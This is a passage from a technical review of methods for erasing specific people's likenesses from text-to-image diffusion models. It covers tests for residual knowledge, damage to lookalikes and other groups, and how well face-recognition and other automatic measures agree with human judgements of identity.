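A fairer control is a generator that produces good images but was never trained on the subject. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2023) came close to this in *Discovery and Expansion of New Domains within Diffusion Models*, while studying a different question. They took a diffusion model trained only on dog faces and inverted 1,000 images from each of several other categories. The model reproduced human faces as accurately as dog faces, with an average error of 0.073 for both dogs and human celebrities and 0.074 for churches.

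Starting from random noise, that network drew dogs, not people. When the researchers added randomness to the denoising steps, a reproduced human face gradually turned into something more like a dog. The face had been encoded in the starting noise, and the network drew it only as long as the denoising followed that noise exactly.

The experiment used ordinary inversion, so it doesn't show what TINA+ would have done. Still, it gives reason to doubt that checking length would be enough. The starting noises for human faces were about as far apart as those for dogs (an average distance of 611 compared with 607) and equally close to being at right angles, so they had about the same length. But a simple classifier could tell the two groups apart 97% of the time. The noises for unseen faces differed in pattern from those for familiar ones, and that difference may be a better sign of knowledge than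 the reproduced picture.

Without a reference model, a tester could use the erased model to invert photographs of strangers known to be absent from its training data. If STEREO's altered model reproduced 94% of the strangers' faces as recognisably as it did Taylor Swift's, the test would have measured general drawing ability. The case that the model retained information about Swift would be much stronger if it reproduced few of them. The differences between the results for Swift, Musk and Lambert can't replace this test, because STEREO may have damaged the three altered models to different degrees.

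A tester can also show the model only part of the face. A complete picture already contains the likeness, so a capable generator may score close to 100% whether or not it was trained on images of the person. If the tester hides the eyes and nose but leaves the hair and clothes, the model has to generate the missing features. As with details that a description leaves out, an erased model with residual knowledge would probably get the hidden features right more often than the reference model. The score should count only the pixels in the hidden area, since the tester supplied the rest.

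### Possible or likely

Finding some starting noise that leads to the target is less informative than measuring how often the model would get there by itself. Zhu (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Attacks*, proposes measuring this as a barrier, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model draws the concept. A model that draws it in 1% of its pictures would have a barrier of 4.6, and one that draws it once in a million pictures, 13.8. Direct counting can't measure very small probabilities, so Zhu estimates the barrier from the smallest push that makes the denoising process produce a picture two different detectors recognise as the concept.

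The tests covered objects and nudity in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Zhu compared pairs of erasures of the same concept, and in all 18 pairs the one with the higher barrier drew the concept less often in 1,500 ordinary pictures. Eleven pairs were fairly easy to rank because they included a method that leaves the weights unchanged and had a barrier near zero, but the other seven followed the same pattern.

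The estimates work only as a ranking. For nudity, ESD had a barrier of 75.5, which taken literally would mean less than one nude picture in 10³². The model actually produced nudity in 9.8% of pictures, which implies a barrier of about 2.3. Partly for this reason, Zhu bases every claim on the order of the results. The audit's prompts also named the concept, so it measures how thoroughly an erasure works when someone asks for the target directly. Some erasures with high barriers still failed against a text-based attack. To apply the idea to a person, a tester would need an empty or neutral prompt and a reference model's barrier for comparison.

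Developers have also begun to use the starting noise in training. *Unlearning at the Starting Line* (2026) describes finding the starting noises most likely to bring back an erased concept and training the model against them. This improved forgetting by an average of 32.66% in relative terms across five erasure methods.

### How quickly the model relearns

Another way to test for residual knowledge is to retrain the altered model and measure how much training it needs to relearn the concept. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, did this after erasing ten kinds of object with ESD and UCE. They retrained the models with either DreamBooth or a reversed form of ESD's training that pushes the model towards the concept. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the objects.

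| Stage | Erased with ESD | Erased with UCE |
|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| After erasure | 0.5% | 11.2% |
| After reversed ESD training | 76.7% | 48.8% |
| After DreamBooth | 47.0% | 58.3% |

Both treatments were short, at about 200 and 500 training steps. Liu and Zhang timed the runs for only one object, a cassette player, and each took less than seven minutes on a single graphics card. Five artists' styles also came back. Liu and Zhang conclude that the erasures suppressed the concepts without eliminating them.

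Speed alone doesn't justify that conclusion, because DreamBooth is designed to teach a model things it doesn't know. After UCE and DreamBooth, the classifier recognised chain saws in 98.5% of pictures, compared with 77.3% before any erasure, so the example pictures had evidently added something beyond what the original model could do. The reversed training has a different problem, because it needs a signal from a model that can distinguish the concept from its surroundings, and the paper's notation doesn't make clear whether that was the erased model or the original. If it was the original, the recovered knowledge could have come from there.

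The missing figure is the time that a model with no knowledge of the subject would need. Let $n_E$ be the number of training steps after which the erased model draws the target in, say, half of its pictures, and $n_R$ the number that a reference model needs with the same photographs and settings. The relearning advantage is then

$$1 - \frac{n_E}{n_R}$$

If, hypothetically, the erased model needs 40 steps and the reference model needs 200, the advantage is 0.8, and the erased model very probably kept something. If both need 200, the advantage is 0, and the seven minutes would show only that the generator learns quickly. The advantage could also be negative, because an erasure that pushes the model away from a face might make that face harder to learn than a stranger's.

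Where no reference model exists, a group of strangers could again serve as the comparison. The group would need to include faces as distinctive as the target's, because a generator may learn average faces faster. Results vary between training runs, so each person would need several runs. Methods that can learn a face from a single photograph may produce a good likeness in both models almost immediately, which would hide any difference, so the comparison should start with very few training steps and pictures of modest quality.

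## What erasing one person does to other people's faces

In the recovery tests on objects and artists' styles, the two erasures that resisted best, STEREO and gradient ascent, also did the most damage to unrelated concepts. An engineer could make any face unrecoverable by ruining the generator. An erasure therefore also needs specificity, which means that the target goes and everyone else stays. Thakral, Glaser and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion-based Foundation Models*, express this as two conditions on the original model $\theta$ and the altered model $\theta'$, for every prompt $x$:

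$$P_{\theta'}(c_{\text{tar}} \mid x) \to 0, \qquad P_{\theta'}(c \mid x) \approx P_{\theta}(c \mid x) \ \text{ for every other concept } c$$

They test the second condition separately on the target's closest neighbours, where it is hardest to meet. For a person, these are the adjacent identities, the people closest to the target in looks or associations.

### How the damage spreads

In *Set You Straight*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) compared methods for erasing 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They also prompted each altered model for pictures of 100 other celebrities and checked the pictures of both groups with GIPHY's celebrity detector. The last column gives the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how far generated pictures of everyday scenes are from real photographs.

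| Method | Erased celebrities recognised | Other celebrities recognised | FID, everyday scenes (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered model | 96.5% | 93.9% | 14.0 |
| UCE | 0.1% | 37.9% | 106.6 |
| ESD-x | 27.8% | 27.9% | 14.7 |
| MACE | 4.3% | 84.6% | 12.8 |
| ANT, Li and colleagues' method | 4.3% | 88.1% | 11.7 |

After erasure with ESD-x, the detector recognised the other celebrities less than a third as often as before, but images of everyday scenes looked almost as good. A developer who checked only general picture quality would have missed the loss.

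Some of the damage spreads through names. Li and colleagues point out that John Lennon is hard to preserve when the model has to forget John Wayne. Similarly, Thakral and colleagues found that after ESD erased the blanket flower, a request for a "Sweet William flower" produced a man.

Damage can also spread through whatever the model uses to draw faces in general. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) reports how erasing Bruce Lee with an existing method, AdaVD, affected pictures of four other celebrities. Tom Cruise's pictures had an FID of 13.1, about twice Marilyn Monroe's 6.7, perhaps because he was the only man among the four. The paper's own method, which is meant to separate the target from the shared structure of faces, reduced these figures to 5.9 and 3.3.

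A target's brother or sister is exposed in both ways, because siblings often share a surname as well as features.

### Choosing whom to check

Thakral and colleagues generate pictures of every candidate neighbour, average the embeddings for each, and choose the five candidates whose averages are most similar to the target's. Their experiments with dogs, flowers and birds show that the choice of neighbour matters. When they erased the Welsh springer spaniel with ESD, a classifier's accuracy fell from 95% to 0% for the Brittany spaniel but only from nearly 100% to 61% for the Sussex spaniel. Two testers who each checked only one of these breeds would have disagreed about whether ESD was specific.

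Their own method, FADE, penalises changes to the target's five nearest neighbours during training. Across nine targets, the classifier still recognised 90–97% of the neighbours' pictures after FADE, compared with 4–48% after ESD. Forty volunteers gave FADE only 52% for removing the target, while the classifier gave it almost 100%, though most people find dog breeds hard to tell apart.

Different methods of choosing a person's neighbours can give quite different lists. Shivam and colleagues chose four neighbours for each of their eight celebrities, mainly by meaning. Barack Obama's were Joe Biden, Donald Trump, Narendra Modi and Abraham Lincoln. When they compared whole pictures instead, Bradley Cooper's neighbours included Scarlett Johansson, presumably because the two actors' pictures have similar settings. In the model's representations of names, Barack Obama's nearest neighbour is Michelle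 Obama. An edit to his name seems most likely to affect her, but she wasn't among the four.

Face recognition finds lookalikes more directly. *The Nearest Target Is the Wrong One* (Tok, 2026) used it to find 30 people in a celebrity collection with unusually close lookalikes, then redirected each person's embedding to a lookalike's before it reached Arc2Face. Afterwards, face recognition identified the lookalikes in 80% of their own pictures and randomly chosen people in 98% of theirs.

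This resembles spillover but may have another cause, and there is no figure from before the edit to compare it with. When Tok used each of the three lookalikes as the replacement, the software recognised the nearest 54% of the time, the middle one 92% and the furthest 94%. These figures average 80%, which was also the rate for all three lookalikes together, whichever one Tok used. So the nearest lookalike probably scored about 54% even when someone else was the replacement.

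The nearest lookalikes had an average similarity of 0.87 to the target, compared with 0.34 for the middle ones. Some of the nearest may be the target, listed in the collection a second time under a different label. Software choosing between two labels for one person would be right about half the time.

### Protecting the neighbours

A developer can add neighbours to the list of concepts that an erasure has to preserve, but this can bring the target back. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) introduces EraseBench, which covers over 100 objects and artists' styles, grouped by how they are related, but not people's faces. The table shows how often a classifier recognised each kind of concept.

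| Method | Erased objects | Similar objects | Styles similar to an erased one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered model | 86.5% | 85.0% | 69.0% |
| UCE | 41.8% | 82.7% | 61.0% |
| ESD | 24.5% | 65.9% | 40.3% |
| MACE | 15.6% | 66.4% | 49.2% |
| Receler | 8.1% | 65.4% | 22.8% |

UCE damaged similar concepts the least, but it also erased the target least thoroughly. When Amara and colleagues erased "cat" and added tigers, panthers and other similar animals to the preserved list one at a time, pictures of those animals improved but stayed worse than the original model's, and cats gradually reappeared. Preserving the sister of an erased person might bring back the erased person's face in the same way.

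### Erasure minus damage

The Adjacency-Weighted Unlearning Score, which Shivam and colleagues introduced, combines both goals in one number. It uses CLIP, an OpenAI model that measures how well a picture matches a text. If $m_0(p)$ is the match between prompt $p$ and its picture before the edit and $m_s(p)$ the match afterwards, the relative drop is

$$\delta(p) = \max\!\Big(0,\ \frac{m_0(p) - m_s(p)}{m_0(p)}\Big)$$

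The score is the average drop for prompts about the target minus the average drop for all other prompts. Those other prompts are the ones about the four adjacent people and nine general ones, such as "man in black suit".

Suppose the match falls from 0.30 to 0.21 for Obama, a relative drop of 0.30. It falls from 0.28 to 0.266 for Biden, a relative drop of 0.05, and rises for the man in the suit, which counts as 0. The average drop for the other two is 0.025, so the score is 0.30 − 0.025 = 0.275.

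The face-based version uses the change in the face instead of the drop in match. This change is 1 minus the ArcFace similarity between the pictures before and after the edit. The face-based version also leaves out the general prompts. If Obama's similarity is 0.20 and Biden's is 0.90, the score is 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70.

Shivam and colleagues reported both scores for Counterfactual Feature Steering, which edits the text encoder's output, and for six other methods, averaged over the eight celebrities. The table shows five of the seven. For the first two columns, if one of the other methods had an adjustable strength, they used the strength that gave it the best overall score. The last two columns show every method at full strength.

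| Method | Overall score | Face-based score | Erasure, full strength | Damage, full strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual Feature Steering | 0.296 | 0.636 | 0.306 | 0.011 |
| Concept Steerers | 0.279 | −0.077 | 0.479 | 0.447 |
| ESD | 0.262 | 0.138 | 0.394 | 0.132 |
| SAeUron | 0.233 | 0.300 | 0.450 | 0.255 |
| UCE | 0.198 | 0.543 | 0.235 | 0.037 |

Counterfactual Feature Steering came first on both scores. Concept Steerers came second on the overall score, but its negative face-based score means other people's faces changed more than the target's. It might have done better on faces at a different strength, since the researchers chose that strength for the overall score. UCE came last of these five on the overall score and second on the face-based score.

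After Counterfactual Feature Steering, the average ArcFace similarity to the unedited output was 0.160 for the targets and 0.760 for the adjacent people. An edit that left the adjacent people's faces unchanged would have scored 1. However, the unaltered model's pictures of the same person from different prompts score only 0.15 to 0.66 against each other, so the adjacent people probably remained recognisable. The averages come from only 38 pictures of targets and 56 of adjacent people.

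Cristiano Ronaldo and Lionel Messi are harder to separate than most pairs because the directions that the method removes for them overlap. Shivam and colleagues accept that erasing one could affect the other. As a simplified example, suppose the cosine between the two directions is 0.4 and a prompt for Messi extends 5 units along Messi's direction. It then also extends 5 × 0.4 = 2 units along Ronaldo's. Erasing Ronaldo removes those 2 units, which leaves 5 − 2 × 0.4 = 4.2 units along Messi's direction, a loss of 16%.

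### What a single score hides

Counterfactual Feature Steering came first overall, although three of the other four methods in the table erased more at full strength. It won because it did almost no damage and the score weights erasure and damage equally. If damage counted for less than about 73% as much as erasure, ESD would overtake it.

Combining the numbers differently can change which method ranks first. Thakral and colleagues use the harmonic mean of erasure and retention, which is low if either is low. With retention taken as 1 minus damage, the harmonic mean of the full-strength figures would put SAeUron first (0.56) and Counterfactual Feature Steering fourth of the five (0.47). That ranking is no better, since SAeUron often left no detectable face in the targets' pictures. The benchmark *Genμ* combines five measures, including resistance to adversarial prompts, in one score.

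Averaging also hides how the damage is distributed. If the four adjacent people and nine general prompts count equally, one person whose match falls by half while nothing else changes adds 0.5 / 13 = 0.038 to the damage. UCE's figure of 0.037 could therefore mean a slight loss on all 13 or a severe loss for one person.

A fairer comparison would first set a level of erasure that every method must reach, such as a maximum share of pictures in which viewers recognise the target. It would then compare the damage done by the methods that reach it, and report the figure for the worst-affected person as well as the average.

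### When a lookalike wants to stay

Suppose a woman asks a developer to erase her, but her identical twin wants to keep making pictures of herself. If the generator works from names, the developer can probably satisfy both, although erasing one twin may affect pictures of the other because they share a surname. If it works from photographs, the requests may be incompatible. *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (2026) tested synthetic "twins", pairs of faces generated from one description. Face recognition systems matched them in 47–66% of passport comparisons. Real identical twins would presumably be harder to tell apart.

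The target's claim is usually stronger, because a degrading picture can do lasting harm, while the twin loses only a convenience. This is less clear if the twin is an actress who earns money from licensed pictures of herself, or as the erased region grows to include strangers. Tok's recognition threshold accepts about 1% of pairs of different people as a match. On a service with 100 million users, a filter using that threshold would block roughly a million people for resembling one target.

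A company that runs the generator on its own servers could let the twin prove who she is and then accept her photographs. A developer who releases the weights can't do this. Lookalikes could also object to being used as the replacement, and Tok recommends using synthetic faces or people who have consented instead.

### Whose faces are most exposed

Spillover may be worse for groups whose faces a generator draws too much alike, because an edit around one person is likely to affect more of the others. *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* reports that 70% of the West African faces generated by Z-Image-Turbo were near-duplicates, compared with 26% of the Northern European ones. The size of the gap depends on the generator. Excess similarity, measured relative to real faces, was 2.2 times as high among non-white faces as among white faces for Qwen, but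 only 1.1 times as high for FLUX.2 klein.

Erasure can also change whom a generator draws by default. Wei and colleagues found that all five methods they tested shifted the generator's output towards men and white people, to varying degrees. Some generators already over-represent these groups. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) found that Google's Imagen 4 Fast over-represented white people by 20% in pictures of occupations.

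Damage to people in such groups may also be harder to detect. Alper and colleagues used the variety of a generator's faces to predict how well it had learned a person's face. In one model, the prediction explained 60% of the variation for white public figures and 39% for Black ones. The test included 901 white people and only 65 Black people, so the 39% estimate is less certain.

*Bias Redistribution in Visual Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes the effects of unlearning on fairness as largely unexplored. Shivam and colleagues' comparison can't show whether erasing Barack Obama damages the model's pictures of other Black people, because none of the four people they checked when testing his erasure is Black.

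## How well automatic measures match human judgement of identity

Most of the evidence that an erasure removed its target, or left other people unaffected, comes from software used in place of human viewers. How closely its results match human judgement depends on the measure.

### The celebrity classifier

*Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2024; presented at the computer-vision conference ICCV in 2025) tested seven erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Its 33 targets included ten celebrities, among them Taylor Swift, Elon Musk and Brad Pitt. A language model wrote about 10,000 prompts for each target, each with up to three added details such as clothing, setting or action. As in EMMA, the GIPHY detector then checked each picture for the celebrity.

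Moon and colleagues also tried prompts in five other European languages and prompts that a program had optimised to make the model draw the celebrity again. The table covers four of the seven methods, and its last column shows how often the model could still draw things whose names are closely related to the celebrity's.

| Method | English prompts | Other languages | Optimised prompts | Related things still drawn (higher is better) |
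|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered model | 62.8% | 68.6% | 43.7% | 48.2% |
| AC, which trains the model to draw a substitute | 2.2% | 12.8% | 4.6% | 42.9% |
| ESD | 8.5% | 7.1% | 3.6% | 20.4% |
| UCE | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 37.1% |
| MACE | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.9% | 24.1% |

Moon and colleagues concluded that no method was best at everything. On average across the four kinds of target (celebrities, artists' styles, fictional characters and offensive content), Receler removed targets most thoroughly but was the worst at drawing the rest of the prompt. Celebrities looked like the easiest category, since every method brought them below 10%.

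That may partly reflect the detector. It failed to find the celebrity in 37% of the unaltered model's pictures, because the model drew the person badly or because the face was small, turned away or partly hidden. Moon and colleagues cite the detector's 98% accuracy, but that figure leaves out the quarter of faces with the lowest confidence scores. A half-erased face would probably fall in that group. If the detector gives no name or names another celebrity, the picture counts as a successful erasure, even if the target's friends would recognise the face.

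The detector also can't score anyone outside its fixed list of celebrities. The test of related things doesn't solve this problem for lookalikes, because it uses the 100 dictionary entries that CLIP places closest to the target, and these may not be people.

### ArcFace similarity

ArcFace similarity comes from a network trained to decide whether two photographs show the same person. *MYSTIQUE* (Cheng, Hyde and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is different from judging how closely two faces resemble each other. Recognition networks learn to tolerate blurry or badly lit photographs, so they can miss fine detail, and they respond little to the shape of the face. A picture can therefore score highly even when its mouth and jaw are wrong.

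Face recognisers work from a close crop that leaves out the setting and most of the hair. Even so, Cheng and colleagues cite earlier research in which hairstyle and hair colour affected the embeddings.

The score also depends on face size. Phota Labs, which sells a tool for preserving people's likenesses, tested OpenAI's GPT Image 2 on people whose photographs it had. *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models* (Ren, Zhang and Xia, 2026) reports that the average similarity to the right person was about 0.71 when the face was large and 0.56 when it took up less than a tenth of the picture's height. The generator may have drawn small faces less accurately, or the recogniser may have had too few pixels to work with. Either way, an edit that merely made people stand further from the camera would lower the score.

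It is also unclear how low a score needs to be. Wei, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Private is Private?*, calibrated three recognition networks, including ArcFace, on three million pairs of photographs of different people. The networks mistook one pair in a thousand for the same person when the cut-off for their combined similarity was 0.247, and one in ten thousand when it was 0.316. PIU, the method that redirects face embeddings, left an average similarity of 0.31 to the erased person, which would count as a match at the first cut-off but not the second. The comparison is rough, because the PIU experiment used one network and compared each picture with an average of several photographs.

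Results also differ between networks. One method in the same experiments alters photographs so that software can't match them. At the one-in-a-thousand cut-offs, ArcFace failed to match 97% of the altered photographs, and another network, AdaFace, failed to match 87%. A tester who used only ArcFace would have missed about three-quarters of the faces that AdaFace matched.

### When there is little to erase

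ArcFace scores can be hard to interpret even when they look sensible. For example, with Counterfactual Feature Steering, which edits the text encoder's output, the average similarity between the targets' faces before and after the edit was 0.160.

That average leaves out the 20.8% of the targets' pictures (about ten) in which the software found no face, compared with 3.4% for adjacent people. If the edit ruined those faces, leaving them out undermines the claim that the model still works but not the claim of erasure. If the software missed recognisable faces, the erasure looks better than it was. For example, adding ten faces with a similarity of 0.5 would raise the average to 0.23.

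The reference faces also came from the unedited generator, which drew some targets so inconsistently that the edit could only replace one face that didn't resemble the target with another. Shivam and colleagues report better consistency for most targets, with similarities of about 0.45 or more, and accept that the others are weaker tests.

A tester could allow for this by comparing everything with real photographs. Let $s_0$ be the average similarity of the unedited model's pictures to photographs of the target, $s_1$ the same figure after the edit, and $s_u$ the similarity between the target and unrelated people. The share of the likeness removed is then

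$$\frac{s_0 - s_1}{s_0 - s_u}$$

Suppose $s_u$ is 0.05 and two targets both score 0.10 after the edit. If the first scored 0.55 before it, the edit removed 0.45 / 0.50, or 90%, of the likeness. If the second scored 0.12, the edit removed 0.02 / 0.07, or 29%. A drop of 0.02 is so small that it could be noise, so the second target should not count as evidence for or against the method.

### CLIP scores and whole-image distance

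A CLIP score measures how well an image matches the whole prompt, including details unrelated to the person's identity. If an edited model is given "Barack Obama at a podium" and draws a stranger in a dark suit at a podium, the picture still fits most of the prompt. If it draws Obama's face in a garden, the score may fall although the likeness is intact. CLIP also needs to have learned what the named person looks like, so its scores are of little use for private individuals.

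Whole-image distance has a similar weakness. The usual measure, LPIPS, compares how a vision network responds to two pictures, so it is affected by a new background or pose as well as a new face. Shivam and colleagues warn that both measures can respond to things other than identity.

Their own results show how much the choice of measure matters. They calculated three scores for erasure minus damage, based on CLIP, ArcFace and LPIPS. Counterfactual Feature Steering came first on all three. The next four on the CLIP-based score were Concept Steerers, ESD, SAeUron and UCE, in that order, and the other two scores ranked those four in exactly the reverse order.

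### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model, which takes pictures and text and answers in words, can judge a likeness without being limited to a fixed list of people. Pham and colleagues used one to rate how closely pictures resembled ten celebrities. Moon and colleagues used one for artists' styles and fictional characters, where no specialised classifier existed. They gave it three pictures that the unaltered image generator drew from a prompt, followed by the edited generator's picture from the same prompt, and it reasoned step by step about whether the target was still there.

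On pictures with known answers, the judge InternVL2.5-8B correctly identified 83.2% of the cartoon characters and 82.5% of the artistic styles, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B identified 85.1% and 76.1%. These errors matter more after an erasure than before it. If a judge misses about one in six of the characters that are present, a measured erasure rate of 90% could really be 88%, and the misses are likely to be concentrated among partial likenesses. The judge's instructions make this worse because they require it to answer "yes" only when it has no doubt.

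The figures don't transfer to faces. A judge can check an image of Mickey Mouse for round black ears and red shorts, but a verbal list of someone's facial features leaves out most of what makes the person recognisable. A judge that knows the target's name could also be swayed by clothes and setting. That would make it a better model of a casual viewer than ArcFace in some cases, but its score wouldn't show whether the result depended on the face or on the clothes or setting. Moon and colleagues name their reliance on such a judge as the benchmark's main limitation, though they expect it to capture relative differences between methods.

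### Learning resemblance from people

Researchers can also train a measure on human judgements. For *AlignFace*, Huang, Zhang and Lim (2026) took photographs of 120 people and used editing software to make two altered versions of each, changing 3 to 15 facial features at a time. They asked 78 raters which version looked more like the original. Another 611 raters answered the same question about one feature at a time, such as eye size or jaw width, for 20 features in all. The resulting model predicts how similar two faces look overall and how much each feature contributes.

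The measure agreed with human choices 87.0% of the time, but the researchers had removed the cases in which raters were split more evenly than 70 to 30. Those cases may be the most relevant to erasure, where the hard question is whether a half-altered face still looks like the target. Both versions also came from the same photograph, so the result doesn't show how well the measure would compare a generated picture with a snapshot taken ten years earlier.

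Raters gave more weight to facial proportions and forehead height for faces from their own ethnic group, and more weight to skin colour and cheek shape for faces from another. A single similarity score can't express this difference. An edit that changed the target's proportions but kept their skin colour and cheeks could therefore persuade viewers from the target's own group that they were seeing someone else, while others still saw a resemblance. The analysis covered only White and Asian raters, and only 40 of the 120 people in the photographs were Asian.

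Overall, face proportions and forehead height had much more influence than mouth size or lip colour. The small influence of mouth size fits Abudarham and Yovel's list of critical features, but face proportion was among the less important features in their experiment. Again, the task may explain the difference, since judging which of two edits is closer to an original is not the same as deciding whether two photographs show the same man.

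### Which networks see faces as people do

Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, asked what kind of training makes a network judge faces as people do. They built six networks with the same basic design. Two learned to recognise individuals and two to reconstruct pictures of faces, one of each kind from real photographs and the other from computer-generated faces. A fifth learned to work out the shape, pose and lighting behind a computer-generated face, and the sixth to classify everyday objects. They then had 864 participants arrange sets of six face pairs from "same person" to most different, and checked which network's ordering came closest to the participants'.

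On randomly chosen pairs of computer-generated faces seen from the front, the six networks did not differ significantly in how well they predicted people's judgements. Random pairs tend to differ in colour, shape, apparent age and everything else at once, so almost any measure puts them in roughly the right order. The researchers therefore searched for pairs on which the networks disagreed, and these revealed clear differences in how well the networks matched people. None of the networks predicted people's judgements of the front-facing pairs as well as the agreement among participants would have allowed.

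Which network best predicted human judgements depended on the faces. When the two faces in a pair were turned at different angles, the network trained to infer shape and lighting and the one trained to reconstruct real photographs did best. With photorealistic faces, the network trained to recognise individuals from real photographs did best. This is encouraging for ArcFace, which was trained in a similar way but wasn't one of the six networks tested. The results also suggest that testers validating a measure for erasure should show people generated pictures on which the measures disagree, because agreement on easy pictures proves little. All the faces in the experiment were invented, so it can't show how well any network predicts the judgements of people who know the face.

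### A high score and a poor likeness

ArcFace scores and human judgements differed sharply in a test of identity transfer, which puts a target's face into a picture of someone else while keeping the original expression, lighting and hair. Cheng and colleagues compared their method, MYSTIQUE, with eight others. In each trial, a rater saw three photographs of the target and two results, and chose which result looked more like the target and which looked more realistic.

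The InSwapper method had the highest ArcFace score, 0.715, compared with 0.601 for MYSTIQUE and 0.677 for real photographs of the targets. Yet raters preferred MYSTIQUE's likeness to InSwapper's in 98% of trials. InSwapper had kept most of the other person's jawline, which people noticed but the ArcFace score evidently did not reflect. FaceDancer had the lowest ArcFace score, 0.394, but lost to MYSTIQUE in only 81% of trials.

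If a generated face scores higher than a real photograph, something other than likeness has probably raised its score. Cheng and colleagues note that the score favours methods trained with the same recogniser. In erasure, training with a recogniser could instead make the score misleadingly low. GUIDE, which redirects faces inside a GAN, uses face embeddings in both training and evaluation, so part of its low similarity may come from fitting the recogniser rather than from changing what people see.

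There is reason for some caution about the 98%. Raters gave the same answer to the questions about likeness and realism in 87% of trials, so they may have been choosing the better-looking picture. Of the eight methods, the three that lost least often were also the three that an automatic measure of realism ranked highest. Agreement between raters was also modest, with a kappa of 0.34, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The raters were mostly judging people they didn't know from three photographs.

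Ren and colleagues tried to avoid that last problem. They generated pictures of ten people and collected about 1,000 comparisons from those people and others who knew them personally. Their company's own product came first, as it had on ArcFace similarity. But the raters weighed likeness, picture quality and how well the picture matched the prompt in a single choice, so the study can't show that people who know a face agree with ArcFace about likeness.

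### Faces that only people or only machines recognise

An automatic face recogniser may fail to match an erased face to the original person even though people still recognise them, or it may match the face when people take it for someone else. A study of de-identification, which alters photographs to hide who is in them, found examples of both mistakes.

Wei, Yu and colleagues ran twelve methods on almost 100,000 photographs and measured how often the three recognition networks together stopped matching the altered photograph to its original. They then showed original and altered photographs side by side to 22 people, who answered "same person", "different people" or "unsure". The table gives results for six of the methods, with the networks set to make one false match in a thousand.

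| Method | How it alters the picture | No longer matched by recognisers | Judged "same person" by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI-DIM | Adds noise designed to fool recognisers | 93.5% | 88.6% |
| TIP-IM | Adds noise designed to fool recognisers | 93.0% | 90.9% |
| PGD | Adds noise designed to fool recognisers | 7.9% | 100% |
| CIAGAN | Replaces the face | 95.9% | 11.4% |
| G²Face | Generates a new face, keeping its geometry and expression | 1.0% | 61.4% |
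| DiffAM | Regenerates the face with different make-up | 0.4% | 63.6% |

People said "same person" for TIP-IM's pictures nine times out of ten, although the pictures' average similarity to the originals was about 0.01, no higher than between two strangers. The recognisers matched 99% of G²Face's pictures, but people confidently saw the same person in slightly more than six cases out of ten. The human figures come from only 44 judgements per method, so the true human rate for G²Face could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 77%.

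TIP-IM adds noise to its pictures specifically to defeat recognisers. An edited generator doesn't normally add anything like it, so people and recognisers should usually disagree less after erasure. The recognisers' ranking matched the human one exactly among the five methods that add noise, and again among the seven that generate new content. Across all twelve, the two rankings were only weakly related (a correlation of 0.25 in the expected direction, where 1 would be perfect). ArcFace is therefore probably better at comparing two strengths of one erasure method than at comparing an edit to a name with an edit to the whole network.

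The same study compared LPIPS with people's ratings of how natural the pictures looked. The rank correlation was zero, so a low whole-image distance isn't a good sign that a picture looks real either.

A computer search can produce many faces that recognition software matches to a given face but people mostly don't. In *Exploring the Lands Between*, Mecke, Buschek and colleagues (2024) began with one invented face and had a program modify a different one until recognition software accepted the two as the same person. They collected 11,200 ratings of these and other pairs from 100 people, who mostly saw the pairs made this way as different people. The software also made the opposite mistake, since adding glasses lowered its similarity scores more than people's.

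If an attacker trying to recover an erased face uses a recogniser to pick the best candidate in each round, the search may end at a face that the recogniser matches to the erased person but people do not. A tester who counts such matches would overstate the model's residual knowledge, so people need to check them.

### Which mistake matters

For someone worried about fake pictures of themselves, the worse mistake is for ArcFace to miss a face that people still recognise, because an employer or a voter will judge the picture by eye. Such a picture could also do more damage than an ordinary fake, because a website that uses face matching to find and remove pictures of the target would miss it.

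Face search engines and police systems match faces automatically, so a generated image of a criminal who looks like a stranger to people could still turn up in a search for the target or lead an investigator to them. Human raters would not reveal this harm, because it comes from the automatic match itself. A tester would need to use several current recognition networks, set to the thresholds that such systems use, because an image that escapes ArcFace may still match the target in other networks.

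The effects of the two mistakes are reversed for people whom an erasure should spare. A recogniser exaggerates the damage if it stops matching a face that people still recognise, and hides the damage if it keeps matching the face of the erased person's sister after her jaw has changed. The ratings in MYSTIQUE suggest that the second mistake is a real risk, since a wrong jawline lowered InSwapper's score so little.

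## A human recognition test for erasure

People should judge whether the target is still recognisable, because automatic classifiers are less reliable on pictures made after erasure. In their EMMA benchmark, Wei and colleagues labelled pictures of everyday objects by hand and checked three classifiers against those labels. Agreement was at least 0.965 on a scale from 0 to 1 for the unaltered generator's pictures, but averaged between 0.37 and 0.68 for pictures from generators with an object erased. Partly erased faces are probably no easier to classify than partly erased objects.

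Testing with human viewers avoids this problem, but people guess, lose concentration and may never have heard of the target. The test proposed below takes many of its parts from published research on faces, but nobody seems to have combined them to check an erasure.

### Four questions to ask a viewer

| Task | What the viewer does | Success by guessing | Must the viewer know the face? |
|---|---|---|---|
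| Free naming | Says who is in the picture | Close to 0% | Yes |
| Line-up | Picks the matching face from several | 20% with five options | No |
| Same or different | Says whether two pictures show one person | 50% | No |
| Similarity rating | Scores the resemblance, for example from 1 to 5 | No right answer | No |

The Famous Face Test is psychologists' standard version of free naming. In the version Davies-Thompson and colleagues used, participants see 60 famous faces in random order, with no time limit, and name each one. People who can't recall a name can give biographical details instead, so "the one who played Batman" would count.

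Of the four tasks, free naming by people who know the target best matches how a false likeness causes harm. Someone scrolling through a news feed sees one picture and decides from memory who it shows. A viewer who says "that's my colleague" without any help has made the mistake the target fears. In the other three tasks, the tester supplies a photograph or a set of candidates, which tells the viewer whom to look for.

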